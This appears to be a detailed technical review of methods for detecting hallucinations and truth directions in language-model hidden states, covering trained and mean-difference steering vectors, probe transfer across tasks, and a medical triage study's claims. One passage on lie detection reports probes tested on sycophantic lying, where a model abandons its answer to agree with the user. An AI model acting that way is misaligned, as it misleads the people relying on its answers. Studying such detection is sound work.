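The experiments use four sets of questions with short answers: 817 from TruthfulQA, 9,960 from TriviaQA, 1,000 science questions from SciQ and 3,610 from NQ Open. A quarter of each set is used for testing and 100 questions for validation. Park and colleagues label 32 answers for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of the others. The main models are LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each tested on its own answers.

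| Method, on LLaMA-3.1-8B | Truth labels in training | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity of the answer | None | 0.714 | 0.763 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| Contrast-consistent search | None | 0.664 | 0.601 | 0.771 | 0.626 |
| HaloScope | None | 0.706 | 0.762 | 0.761 | 0.627 |
| SAPLMA | All | 0.782 | 0.837 | 0.773 | 0.628 |
| Prototypes without the vector, both phases | 32 or 64 | 0.520 | 0.502 | 0.571 | 0.521 |
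| Trained TSV, first phase only | 32 or 64 | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.820 | 0.712 |
| Trained TSV, both phases | 32 or 64 | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.761 |
| Trained TSV | All | 0.855 | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.780 |

All of these numbers are AUROCs for telling truthful answers from hallucinated ones. HaloScope is an earlier method that looks for a hallucination subspace in the hidden states of unlabelled answers. SAPLMA is Azaria and Mitchell's neural-network classifier, applied to the unmodified hidden states.

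With 32 labels, the trained TSV comes within 0.013 of the fully labelled version on TruthfulQA and beats SAPLMA by 0.060. It beats SAPLMA in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, losing only with Qwen on TriviaQA (0.798 against 0.820). This consistency is better evidence than any single figure from TruthfulQA, whose test set has only about 204 answers. If half of them are truthful, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a 95% interval of about ±0.055 around the TSV's score of 0.842. Park and colleagues report a spread of 0.002 across three random seeds, which seems to leave out the uncertainty from the small test set.

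The figure of 32 labels leaves out the labels used to choose the layer. Park and colleagues chose the layer for each dataset by its performance on the 100 validation questions, which requires knowing which of those answers are truthful. A developer who followed the same procedure would need 132 labelled answers for TruthfulQA and 164 for the other datasets, which is still far fewer than full labelling would require, at least for the larger sets.

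The supervised comparison might also have been stronger. None of the 11 baselines is a linear probe with a well-chosen penalty on large weights, a type of probe that did better than SAPLMA in later tests.

### Who decides what is truthful

For the main results, an answer counts as truthful if its similarity to a reference answer is above a threshold such as 0.5. BLEURT, a model trained to rate how closely two texts agree in meaning, scores the similarity. A correct answer with unusual wording can therefore count as a hallucination, much as the triage study counted third-person advice as a missed hazard.

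Park and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-4o instead of BLEURT as the judge. For LLaMA on TruthfulQA, the trained TSV's AUROC fell from 0.842 to 0.751, SAPLMA's from 0.782 to 0.707 and HaloScope's from 0.706 to 0.633. For Qwen, the trained TSV's AUROC barely changed (0.873 and 0.872). The trained TSV scored higher than the other methods in this comparison under both judges, so its lead doesn't seem to depend on using BLEURT. Its exact AUROC is less certain, since changing the judge can lower it by 0.09.

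### Ablations and transfer

Without the vector, the method performs at about chance on TruthfulQA, scoring 0.522 after the first phase and 0.520 after both. Park and colleagues conclude that reshaping the hidden states is critical. The comparison is less informative than it looks, because the version without the vector has almost nothing left to train.

The prototypes start as random directions and move by only 1% at each update. With 32 labelled answers and a batch size of 128, each of the 20 passes through the data gives one update. Twenty updates can turn a prototype by at most about 12 degrees. The second phase brings the total to between 40 and 60 updates, which can turn it by at most about 33 degrees. If the code follows the published settings, the prototypes are closer to fixed random targets than to class averages, and the states and prototypes get closer almost entirely because v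 moves the states.

A near-chance result without v would then be unsurprising, even if the original states separated the classes fairly well. SAPLMA's 0.782 on TruthfulQA suggests that the model's unmodified states contain usable information. A fairer control would set each prototype to the average state of its class, or score the answers along the difference between the averages.

Another comparison used LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small additional matrices throughout the model, in place of the vector. With the same training procedure, LoRA reached 0.836 on TruthfulQA. That is 0.006 below the trained TSV, a difference far too small to matter with 204 test answers. The TSV's advantage is therefore mainly its size, about 4,000 trainable numbers compared with LoRA's 3.4 million.

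The vector worked best in roughly the 4th to 10th layers. For Qwen, the chosen layers ranged from 4 to 11, well before layer 23, where Basu and colleagues computed their vector. An early shift passes through more layers, which may give training more ways to separate the answers, but performance was also worse in the very first layers.

Park and colleagues also report that the method improves with larger models, but their figures support this in only one of four comparisons. On SciQ, Qwen's AUROC rises from 0.820 with 7 billion parameters to 0.897 with 14 billion. On TruthfulQA, it falls from 0.873 to 0.836. LLaMA's AUROC falls on both datasets between 8 and 70 billion parameters, from 0.842 to 0.766 on one and from 0.858 to 0.750 on the other. Larger models make different errors, so these comparisons do not test the method on the same answers. The trained TSV still beat the four baselines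 at each size.

Park and colleagues tested transfer by training the vector on TruthfulQA and using it on TriviaQA without further training. The AUROC was 0.798, compared with 0.840 for a vector trained on TriviaQA. This is close to the 0.808 from the first phase with 64 TriviaQA labels, so labels from a different dataset were almost as useful as a small number from TriviaQA. But both datasets consist of short factual questions. The method has not been shown to work on long answers, which they leave to future work.

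### How the two vectors differ

Because Basu and colleagues took their method from Li and colleagues, the shared name doesn't indicate a shared derivation.

| | Trained TSV | Mean-difference TSV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Derivation | Gradient descent through the later layers | Difference between two averages, divided by its length |
| Labels | Whether an answer agrees with a reference answer, plus pseudo-labels | Whether the model's answer to a real hazard contained a listed phrase |
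| Text that the model reads | Question and finished answer | Prompt alone |
| Layer in Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 to 11, depending on the dataset | 23 |
| Purpose | Detect hallucinations in existing answers | Separate reported from missed hazards, then change the answers |
| Use of the vector | Added to every token, for truthful and hallucinated answers alike | Hidden states scored along it; later added to the last token while the model writes |
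| Score behind the AUROC | Probability from the two prototypes at the last layer | Dot product with the vector at layer 23 |
| Cases behind the AUROC | Held-out answers | Probably the cases that built the vector |

The trained TSV's AUROC of 0.842 (0.873 for Qwen) cannot be meaningfully compared with the triage study's 0.814. The TSV figures measure how well the method sorts finished answers into truthful and hallucinated ones, while the triage figure measures how well the prompt's hidden states predict whether the model will report a hazard. An excellent detector of hallucinated answers could be useless for predicting hazard reports.

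The vectors are not interchangeable either. Adding the trained TSV during generation might change the answers unpredictably, because its training never involved generating answers. Scoring hidden states along it might not separate truthful answers from false ones, for the reason given earlier. The mean-difference TSV could serve as a starting value for the trained one, but its formula does not ensure that adding it would separate answers well at the last layer.

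### Later tests and related methods

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of the two approaches. Lee and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. They ran the official code for the trained TSV, and also scored hidden states along the difference between the averages for hallucinated and factual examples. This is the same subtraction as in the triage study, but with truth labels.

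| Method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-Dialogue | FaithDial | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained TSV | 0.812 | 0.677 | 0.642 | 0.710 |
| Score along the difference of means | 0.818 | 0.866 | 0.817 | 0.834 |
| SAPLMA | 0.908 | 0.930 | 0.918 | 0.919 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

The plain difference of means beats the trained TSV by 0.124 on average. That lead comes entirely from the dialogue datasets, for which Lee and colleagues had to adapt the trained TSV's pseudo-labelling. On TruthfulQA, the two methods are practically equal. The comparison also favours the difference of means because it used every label in the training data and the best layer for each model and dataset, while the trained TSV is only partly supervised.

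A larger caveat is that Lee and colleagues used ready-made pairs of factual and hallucinated text, whereas Park and colleagues designed their method for answers that the model writes itself. This difference mattered in a small pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Lee and colleagues computed the difference of means from ready-made TruthfulQA answers and applied it to 817 answers that the model had generated. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly below chance, and the cosine between this direction and the one computed from generated answers was −0.095. They therefore say that their results don't cast doubt on the published figures for the trained TSV.

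Their results do challenge the need for elaborate methods when labels are plentiful. Logistic regression did better than SAPLMA on all three datasets, so the supervised baseline that the trained TSV beat was probably not the strongest available. Neither paper tests whether the trained TSV would still beat logistic regression on generated answers if both had the same 132 or 164 labels.

*PARALLAX* (2026) retested 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B, including HaloScope and SAPLMA, to see how much of their performance came from the way benchmarks are built. SAPLMA reached an AUROC of 0.75 on TruthfulQA but only 0.47 on RAGTruth, which contains answers that models generated from retrieved documents. HaloScope was also near chance on RAGTruth. A high AUROC on short factual questions may therefore be a poor predictor of performance in other settings, and the trained TSV's published tests all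 use short factual questions.

Other researchers have tried to add information that hidden states alone may miss. In *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ask the model whether its own answer is correct and train a second detector to predict whether that judgement is right. If the model judges its answer correct, the answer and the judgement are either both right or both wrong, and if it judges the answer incorrect, exactly one of them is right. Training penalises the two detectors when their predictions break this rule. Only the detector for the original answer is needed afterwards, so the model doesn't have to judge its answers in use. Mi and colleagues class the trained TSV with the detectors based on hidden states, and their own method combines that kind of signal with the model's verbal judgement.

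The training recipe is not specific to truth. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) uses nearly the same one to distinguish text written by language models from text written by people. It also trains a steering vector, assumes von Mises–Fisher clusters and updates the class averages gradually. Its class averages move faster than the vector, whereas the published settings for the trained TSV leave the class averages close to where they started. In both methods, the objective rewards any shift that separates the labelled groups, so a vector trained on BLEURT labels could be separating answers by truth, by length or by resemblance to the reference wording.

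## Whether one truth direction serves different tasks

A direction that marks truth, rather than length or wording, should also separate true from false on material that wasn't used to find it. This transfer can be across topics, formats or tasks. Transfer across topics means that a direction found on statements about numbers also works on statements about vocabulary, as Marks and Tegmark's probes did. Transfer across formats means that the direction still works when the same content is presented differently, for example by adding "not" or by asking the model to judge a statement. Transfer across tasks is the most demanding because the model has to do something different, such as solving a maths problem instead of recalling a fact.

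Some researchers look for a truth direction, while others look for a correctness direction, which marks whether the model's own answer is right. The mean-difference TSV is closer to a correctness direction because Qwen's answers define its two groups.

### Separate probes for seven tasks

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested correctness directions across tasks in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Phi 4 Mini. They used seven sets of questions: general knowledge (NQ and SimpleQA), questions with a passage of text (TriviaQA and SQuAD), biology (BioASQ), simple arithmetic (SVAMP) and longer maths problems (GSM8K). A language model judged whether each answer was correct. They then trained logistic regression probes to predict that verdict from the hidden state at the stop token, which ends the answer. The main results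 come from Qwen's last layer. Probes at three quarters of the model's depth, or one token earlier, gave similar results.

Each probe was then tested on the other six tasks. The probes for TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA worked on one another's questions, but the biology and maths probes mostly failed on other tasks. The cosine similarities between probes followed the same pattern. The similarity was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and NQ and below 0.5 for most other pairs. The lower a probe's cosine similarity to the probe trained on the test task, the further its AUROC fell below that probe's. The correlation was 0.59, so cosine similarity accounts for about 35% of the variation in the loss.

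The reported p-value for this correlation, 3.8 × 10⁻⁵, is too low. Seven tasks give 42 combinations of training and test task but only 21 different cosines, and with 21 points the same correlation has a p-value of about 0.005. Calling directions with cosines below 0.5 "orthogonal" is also an overstatement, since random directions would be much closer to perpendicular.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of the remaining weights, compared with over 30% for TriviaQA and NQ. This low overlap is limited evidence that the tasks have different truth directions, because when several numbers in a hidden state carry almost the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the others. Two probes can therefore use the same signal from different numbers. *Hallucination Neurons and Where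 to Find Them* (2026) reports sparse probes for Gemma 3 4B that transferred between every pair of TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ, although no neuron was common to all three probes.

Even a probe trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task, and so did the best weighted sum of the probes for the six other tasks. A more complex detector with 16 small networks was no better.

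Azizian and colleagues aimed to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers on a task absent from training. With the default threshold, they accepted 34% on average. A stricter calibration method for multiple tasks reduced this to 9%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

### What a joint probe can prove

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that failed transfer between two tasks doesn't rule out a direction that serves both. They propose that general directions, specific ones and many in between coexist, and that a probe trained on one task picks up a mixture of them.

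One study mainly tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using statements that were true or false by definition, empirical fact, logic, fiction or ethics. Probes trained on one of these five kinds of truth worked well on the others. They did only slightly better than chance on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In sycophantic lying, the model drops its original answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt asks for false statements, so a true one breaks the user's expectation. A probe trained on all the data did about as well on each part as the best specialised probe.

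Azizian and colleagues got a similar result but drew the opposite conclusion. Their probe trained on all seven tasks did almost as well as the seven separate probes. But a joint probe can succeed even if the tasks have nothing in common. Suppose correct and wrong trivia answers have the states (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), and correct and wrong sums have (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0). The trivia direction gives every sum a score of 0, for an AUROC of 0.5, and the sum direction does the same for trivia. The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) separates both perfectly, though it only combines two unrelated directions. On a third task where correct and wrong answers differ only in the third number, its AUROC would again be 0.5.

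Testing probes on a task left out of training is therefore harder and more useful, and the probes trained on six tasks failed this test. Six tasks may be too few. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Junteng Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new data, while those trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly.

Ying and colleagues also object to the ordinary cosine, which counts all dimensions equally even though hidden states barely vary along most of them. Their alternative, the Mahalanobis cosine, weights each dimension by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

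cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

For example, the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) have an ordinary cosine of −0.28. But if the first coordinate of the states has a variance of 100 and the second has a variance of 1, the Mahalanobis cosine is 0.97, because the first coordinate accounts for nearly all the variation in both scores.

The Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The Mahalanobis cosine is exactly the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data. Ying and colleagues trained one of those probes on the test task, where it separates true from false almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores closely track it must do well too. The 98% figure is therefore largely the transfer results in another form, but it does make a low ordinary cosine poor evidence that two probes detect different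 things. The losses in AUROC that Azizian and colleagues measured don't depend on either cosine.

### A single axis for facts the model knows

Vicidomini makes the strongest claim for a single direction, but only for facts that a model knows. He works mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B and uses pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Both end in a full stop, and he uses the hidden state at that token, so the final word can't separate the two by itself. He subtracts one state from the other in each pair and takes the direction that captures most of these differences. Swapping "true" and "false" within a pair leaves this axis unchanged, so the labels determine only which end means "true".

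| Material | Pairs | AUROC, single axis | AUROC, logistic regression | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA, mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

All of these scores are held-out scores from five-fold cross-validation, which kept each pair in one fold. In Vicidomini's permutation test, none of the 200 shuffled runs matched the real score on any of the three sets. For the common facts, 95% of the shuffled scores were below 0.664.

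The model completed only 64 of 200 CounterFact prompts correctly, so it probably doesn't know most of those facts. On CounterFact, the averages for true and false sentences were closer together than the typical spread around them, and the two groups overlapped. Vicidomini concludes that truth lies along one dimension for facts the model knows and spreads over many dimensions for facts it doesn't know.

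Logistic regression also did much worse on CounterFact, and the difference between the two methods grew by only 0.011. These figures suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the model contains less information about unfamiliar facts in any linear form. Vicidomini reports that within each model family this difference shrinks as factual knowledge increases, but his table has exceptions. Of the two Gemma models, the one with slightly more factual knowledge had the much larger difference (0.098 against 0.007). The difference was also larger in the Granite model with more factual knowledge.

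The mixed set matters more for transfer. Vicidomini attributes the difference of 0.203 on this set to truth information that a single axis can't hold. However, logistic regression also reduces each state to a score along one direction, and that direction reached 0.841. One direction can therefore serve both datasets reasonably well, but it isn't the one along which the pairs differ most.

### Where transfer stops

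The evidence is strongest for transfer across topics. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) took a model's activations at the last token of each TriviaQA question and computed the difference between the mean for questions it went on to answer correctly and the mean for those it got wrong. In six models, this direction also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals. Classifiers that used only an embedding of the question did slightly better on TriviaQA but worse on the new topics, so the direction reflects more than the subject of the question. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) reports little loss in performance when a probe for unsupported sentences is trained on one collection of news articles and tested on another.

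Truth directions transfer less well across changes of format. Vicidomini's axis from affirmative sentences had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative sentences but 0.079 on negated ones, which means it scored the false sentence above the true one in nearly all pairs of negated sentences. A direction computed from both kinds reached 0.954 on the negated sentences. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that this failure depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on statements about cities ranked the negated versions backwards in layers 4 to 10, but ranked them well from the middle layers on. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the probe's direction, making it almost perpendicular to the original for simple facts.

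Whether a truth direction works across tasks may depend on the number of steps a task takes rather than its subject. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on one-step equations such as "37 + 15 = 52", and it worked almost perfectly on facts about cities. Probes failed on equations with several operations and on statements that required counting cities in a longer list. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that their TriviaQA direction beat the other methods by 28 to 39 points on simple sums and failed only on GSM8K, whose problems take several steps. They nevertheless describe factual and arithmetic correctness as separate.

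Truth directions also may not transfer between datasets for the same task. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on RAGTruth, which includes summaries, and found that they did much worse on the summaries in another benchmark, HaluEval. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), directions from TruthfulQA tended to rank HaluEval's false answers above its true ones for most models. This could happen if the directions partly measure the style of TruthfulQA's answers, which Marín described, and style and truth are related the opposite way in HaluEval.

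| Source | Training material | Test material | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poulis and colleagues | One-step equations | Facts about cities | 0.96 |
| Poulis and colleagues | Counting in lists of two cities | Counting in lists of five | 0.57 |
| *Grounding Probes* | RAGTruth | HaluEval questions | 0.84 to 0.94 |
| *Grounding Probes* | RAGTruth | HaluEval summaries | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| *The Confidence Manifold* | TruthfulQA | FEVER, a fact-checking dataset | 0.51 to 0.76 |
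| *The Confidence Manifold* | TruthfulQA | HaluEval, most models | 0.18 to 0.33 |

A probe trained directly on the lists of five cities reached 0.82, so the information was there and the transferred direction missed it.

### Model size, training and token position

Larger models seem to have more general truth directions. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's probes with a classifier that uses only the wording of a statement. When both were trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, the wording classifier got every one wrong, because the wording that had indicated a true statement now indicated a false one. The probe's accuracy was 7% in the 13B model and 55% in the 70B model, which is barely better than guessing. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found their strongest and most consistent signal in a 70B model.

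Model size can explain only part of the disagreement between Ying and colleagues, who mainly used a 70B model, and Azizian and colleagues, whose largest model was 8B, because Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern of transfer in an 8B model. Their five kinds of truth also consist of short statements, which are more alike than trivia questions and maths problems.

How well truth probes detect lying also depends on the model's training. In the base versions of Llama's 8B and 70B models, which have not been trained as chat assistants, truth probes detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.59 and 0.62.

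The studies also use different token positions. Some use the end of a statement, some the end of a question before the model answers, and some the stop token after a finished answer. They may therefore be measuring different properties, so different results would not necessarily contradict each other.

How well a signal performs also depends on whether answers are compared within one question or across questions. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, found components whose activation was consistently higher for the right answer than for the wrong answer to the same question, but the activations for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily across questions. If the right and wrong answers score 5 and 4 on one question and 2 and 1 on another, the right answer scores higher both times, but the AUROC over all four answers is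 only 0.75. A signal can therefore work in multiple-choice tests and do much worse when each case needs its own score, as in triage.

### Consequences for the triage vector

Basu and colleagues computed their TSV from one model and one task, and they report no transfer test. The closest evidence comes from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, who used the same subtraction, also before the model answers, on models including Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. They needed only about 160 questions for robust performance, so the 144 hazards are not necessarily too few. But each of their questions can be answered with a single fact, whereas a triage case may require Qwen to combine several details and choose a course of action. That is more like the tasks on which transfer failed, so there is little reason to expect the TSV to work outside triage.

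Even transfer within triage is untested. Researchers could compute the vector from 17 of the 18 hazard categories and use it to score the hazards in the remaining category. They would learn very little from testing a vector from the physician-written vignettes on real patients' messages, because those messages include only three reported and nine missed hazards, which make 27 pairs of one reported and one missed hazard.

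The benign messages are a better test. They were not used to compute the vector, and Qwen correctly cleared 216 of them and wrongly flagged 40, which gives 8,640 pairs of one cleared and one flagged message. The cleared messages should score higher if the TSV marks correctness, whereas the flagged ones should if it marks Qwen's readiness to recommend urgent action.

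## What the vector from the triage study represents

Basu and colleagues take the mean-difference TSV as evidence that Qwen's internal state shows whether the model will act on what it knows. The vector could also represent a readiness to raise alarms, the strength of the danger signs in a message, or the message's subject. Some of these interpretations predict different results for the 256 benign messages, which the vector's formula excludes.

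### Three directions from four averages

Averaging the hidden states in each cell of the confusion matrix gives m_TP, m_FN, m_FP and m_TN. Three differences between these averages are of interest.

| Difference | Formula | Cases compared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard, H | (m_TP + m_FN)/2 − (m_FP + m_TN)/2 | Messages with and without a hazard |
| Alarm, A | (m_TP + m_FP)/2 − (m_FN + m_TN)/2 | Answers that report a hazard and answers that don't |
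| Correctness, C | (m_TP + m_TN)/2 − (m_FN + m_FP)/2 | Right and wrong answers |

Adding and subtracting the last two formulas gives

m_TP − m_FN = A + C

m_FP − m_TN = A − C

The TSV is therefore the sum of the alarm and correctness differences, scaled to length 1. No analysis of the 144 hazards can separate the two, because an answer about a real hazard is correct exactly when it raises an alarm. The reverse holds for benign messages, where raising an alarm is the wrong answer.

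For example, suppose the true positives average (3, 2) and the false negatives average (3, 0), so the TSV is (0, 1). If the second number represents alarm, the false positives might average (0, 2) and the true negatives (0, 0). If it represents correctness, these two averages are swapped. The TSV is the same in both cases, but the false positives score higher than the true negatives if the second number represents alarm and lower if it represents correctness.

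Qwen raised no alarm for either the missed hazards or the correctly cleared benign messages. A direction that tracks only alarms should therefore give both groups similar scores, whereas a direction that tracks danger signs should give the missed hazards higher scores.

| What the TSV marks | False positives compared with true negatives | False negatives compared with true negatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
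| Readiness to raise an alarm | Higher | About equal |
| Correctness | Lower | Lower |
| Strength of danger signs | Higher | Higher |
| Subject of the message | Depends on the subjects | Depends on the subjects |

Basu and colleagues don't report either comparison. The study has enough benign messages to distinguish an AUROC below about 0.40 or above 0.60 from chance, so it could detect a moderate effect.

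The comparison would have to hold the source of the messages constant, however. Physicians wrote 55% of the false positives but only 21% of the true negatives, so a vector that detected only physicians' writing style could reach an AUROC of 0.67 and be mistaken for an alarm direction. Comparing only messages from the same source leaves 22 false positives and 46 true negatives among the vignettes, and 18 false positives and 170 true negatives among the real messages. Each comparison could detect only AUROCs that differ from chance by more than about 0.15.

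The keyword rule also makes the false positives harder to interpret. When a reassuring answer ends by telling the patient to "call your doctor" if things get worse, the rule counts it as an alarm because it contains a listed phrase.

### The cosine of 0.50

Basu and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.50 between the TSV and the direction that separates hazardous from benign messages. They call this moderate alignment and conclude that the TSV captures only part of what distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour.

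A cosine of 0.50 means that a quarter of the TSV's squared length lies along the hazard direction and three quarters is perpendicular to it. Since the cosine is positive, the average reported hazard is further along the hazard direction from the benign messages than the average missed hazard is. Qwen seems to report the hazards that look most hazardous in its hidden states.

The overlap is less surprising than it would be for two random directions, because difference-of-means vectors tend to point along the axes on which hidden states vary most, even when the labels are random. Two unrelated difference-of-means vectors have a typical cosine of about 1/√PR, where PR is the participation ratio, which gives 0.22 when PR is 20 and 0.45 when PR is 5.

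The cosine also depends on how often Qwen raised an alarm in each group. It did so for 45.1% of the hazards and 15.6% of the benign messages, so the average hazard state contains more of any alarm signal. If the hazard direction is a plain difference of means, and hazard and alarm add perpendicular shifts of equal length to the hidden state, then the hazard direction is one hazard shift plus 0.295 of an alarm shift. Its cosine with the alarm direction is then 0.28. To reach 0.50, the alarm shift would have to be about twice as long as the hazard shift.

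The same calculation is evidence against the TSV being a pure correctness direction. Qwen was right about 45.1% of the hazards and 84.4% of the benign messages, so the average hazard state would contain less of a correctness signal. If correctness and hazard shifted the state by equal amounts in perpendicular directions, the cosine would be −0.37. A cosine of 0.50 is possible only if the correctness signal overlaps with the hazard signal, in which case the TSV is not a separate marker of correctness.

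Basu and colleagues don't say whether their hazard direction is a difference of means or the probe's weights, and these could point in quite different directions. If it is the weights, neither calculation applies directly, although the sign of the cosine still suggests that the probe tends to score reported hazards as more hazardous.

### Subject matter

If Qwen misses some of the 18 hazard categories more often than others, the TSV will point from the categories Qwen tends to miss towards those it tends to report.

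Basu and colleagues give a breakdown by category only for Steerling-8B, and there the differences are large. Steerling-8B reported 7 of the 9 paediatric emergencies and 7 of the 10 cases of escalating misuse, but only 2 of the 16 adherence hazards and none of the 10 medication reconciliation hazards, which involve discrepancies between lists of a patient's medicines. Ranking the hazards by nothing but their category's reporting rate would separate reported from missed hazards with an AUROC of 0.84. Part of that comes from calculating the rates on the same cases, since random labels would give about 0.7 with so many small categories. Still, a chi-square test on the table gives a p-value below 0.001, so the differences between categories are very unlikely to be due to chance. (The table's columns add up to 51 reported hazards, whereas the paper elsewhere gives 47 for the same vignettes, so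 the exact figures are uncertain.)

Qwen may not have the same weak points, but some difference between subjects is likely because of the keyword rule. Most of the rule's phrases concern emergencies or contacting a doctor. A sensible answer to a privacy problem might tell the coordinator not to share the record, which matches none of those phrases.

A subject direction could also produce the cosine of 0.50. Most benign messages are routine, so a vector that points from administrative problems towards medical emergencies might well also point away from benign messages. Averaging the difference between reported and missed hazards within each category, as suggested earlier for the AUROC, would remove this effect from the vector itself.

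### The argument that Qwen "knows that it knows"

Basu and colleagues use the TSV in a larger argument about what they call the knowledge-action gap:

1. A probe on Qwen's hidden states separates hazardous from benign messages with an AUROC of 0.982, so Qwen knows which messages contain a hazard.
2. Qwen reports only 45.1% of the hazards, so it often fails to act on that knowledge.
3. The TSV separates reported from missed hazards with an AUROC of 0.814, so Qwen's internal state also encodes whether it will act.
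4. Qwen therefore "knows that it knows" but still fails to act.

The TSV doesn't rule out the possibility that the missed hazards were simply harder, although the triage study presents it as a reply to that objection. If Qwen reported the easy hazards and missed the hard ones, a direction that represented difficulty would separate the two groups just as well.

The word "knows" is also open to dispute. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods that map internal directions onto states like belief are too fragile, and that interpretability has to be grounded in behaviour. One behavioural test would be to ask Qwen, for each hazard it missed, whether the message describes a danger to the patient. A correct answer would be better evidence of knowledge than a probe's score, because Qwen would have used the information to answer.

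### What the hazard probe detects

The published gap of 53 points compares an AUROC with a sensitivity. At equal specificity, the gap in sensitivity is about 52 points, which is close to the published figure only by coincidence. The probe is right in 385 of the 400 cases and Qwen in 281, a gap of 26 points in accuracy. The refined parser puts Qwen's sensitivity at 72.9%, so with that parser the gap in sensitivity can't exceed 27 points at any threshold.

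Basu and colleagues acknowledge that the refined parser narrows the gap, but reply that Qwen still fails to recommend urgent action for 27% of the hazards, which is a reasonable point about Qwen's performance. They also call the gap robust to the evaluation format, but they tested only free-text answers.

A bigger problem is that physicians wrote most of the hazard messages, while real patients wrote most of the benign ones. A classifier that used only the source of each message would have a sensitivity of 91.7%, a specificity of 73.4% and an AUROC of 0.83. About two thirds of the 36,864 pairs used to compute the probe's AUROC compare a physician-written hazard with a benign message from a real patient, and the probe could rank all of those correctly from writing style alone.

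Style can't explain the whole result, though. An AUROC of 0.9816 means that the probe ranked about 680 pairs wrongly. Even if all of those errors fell among the 8,976 pairs in which a physician wrote both messages, the probe would still rank 92% of these pairs correctly, so it detects something besides the source, at least in the vignettes. For pairs of real messages, which include just 12 hazards, the same reasoning guarantees only 70%.

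Much of what the vector detects is probably in the words themselves. At layer 0, the probe already has an AUROC of 0.964 and classifies 382 cases correctly, only three fewer than at layer 23. Layer 0 is either the token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that the model looks up for each token, or the output of the first of the 28 layers. If it is the embeddings, their average reflects which words the message contains but not their order, so the probe is little more than a word-count classifier. Later layers do slightly better, which may reflect some use of context, but the AUROC of 0.982 is mostly evidence about the messages rather than about what Qwen computes from them.

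The probe also has information that Qwen lacks. In each round of cross-validation, it learns what these physicians count as a hazard from 320 labelled cases, while Qwen is only told to look for "any clinical hazard requiring action". The labels include privacy and adherence hazards, some of which a reader could reasonably consider non-clinical or not worth acting on. Where Qwen applies a narrower definition than the physicians, that explains the difference between its answers and the probe's. Including labelled examples in Qwen's prompt would reduce the probe's advantage, and training a word-count classifier on the same 320 cases would show how much the hidden states add.

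### What Qwen reports

Under the keyword rule, Qwen's answers have an overall AUROC of 0.648, which is higher than the AUROC for either the physician-written vignettes or the real messages. In the vignettes, Qwen raised an alarm for 47.0% of the hazards and 32.4% of the benign cases. Averaging sensitivity and specificity gives an AUROC of 0.573. For real messages, the rates were 25.0% and 9.6%, and the AUROC is 0.577. The overall AUROC is higher only because Qwen raised alarms more often in the vignettes, for both hazards and benign cases, and the vignettes contain most of the hazards.

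Basu and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, in this case the physicians' labels and Qwen's reports. For the vignettes it is 0.134, with a 95% interval from 0.007 to 0.252. By this measure, Qwen's use of an urgent phrase is only weakly related to whether the physicians saw a hazard.

That makes it more plausible that the TSV represents alarm. If urgent phrases are only loosely connected to real hazards, then sorting the hazards by those phrases mostly sorts them by whatever makes Qwen use them, which could be the mention of a symptom, a message in the patient's own voice, or chance in the sampling.

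### A threshold without self-knowledge

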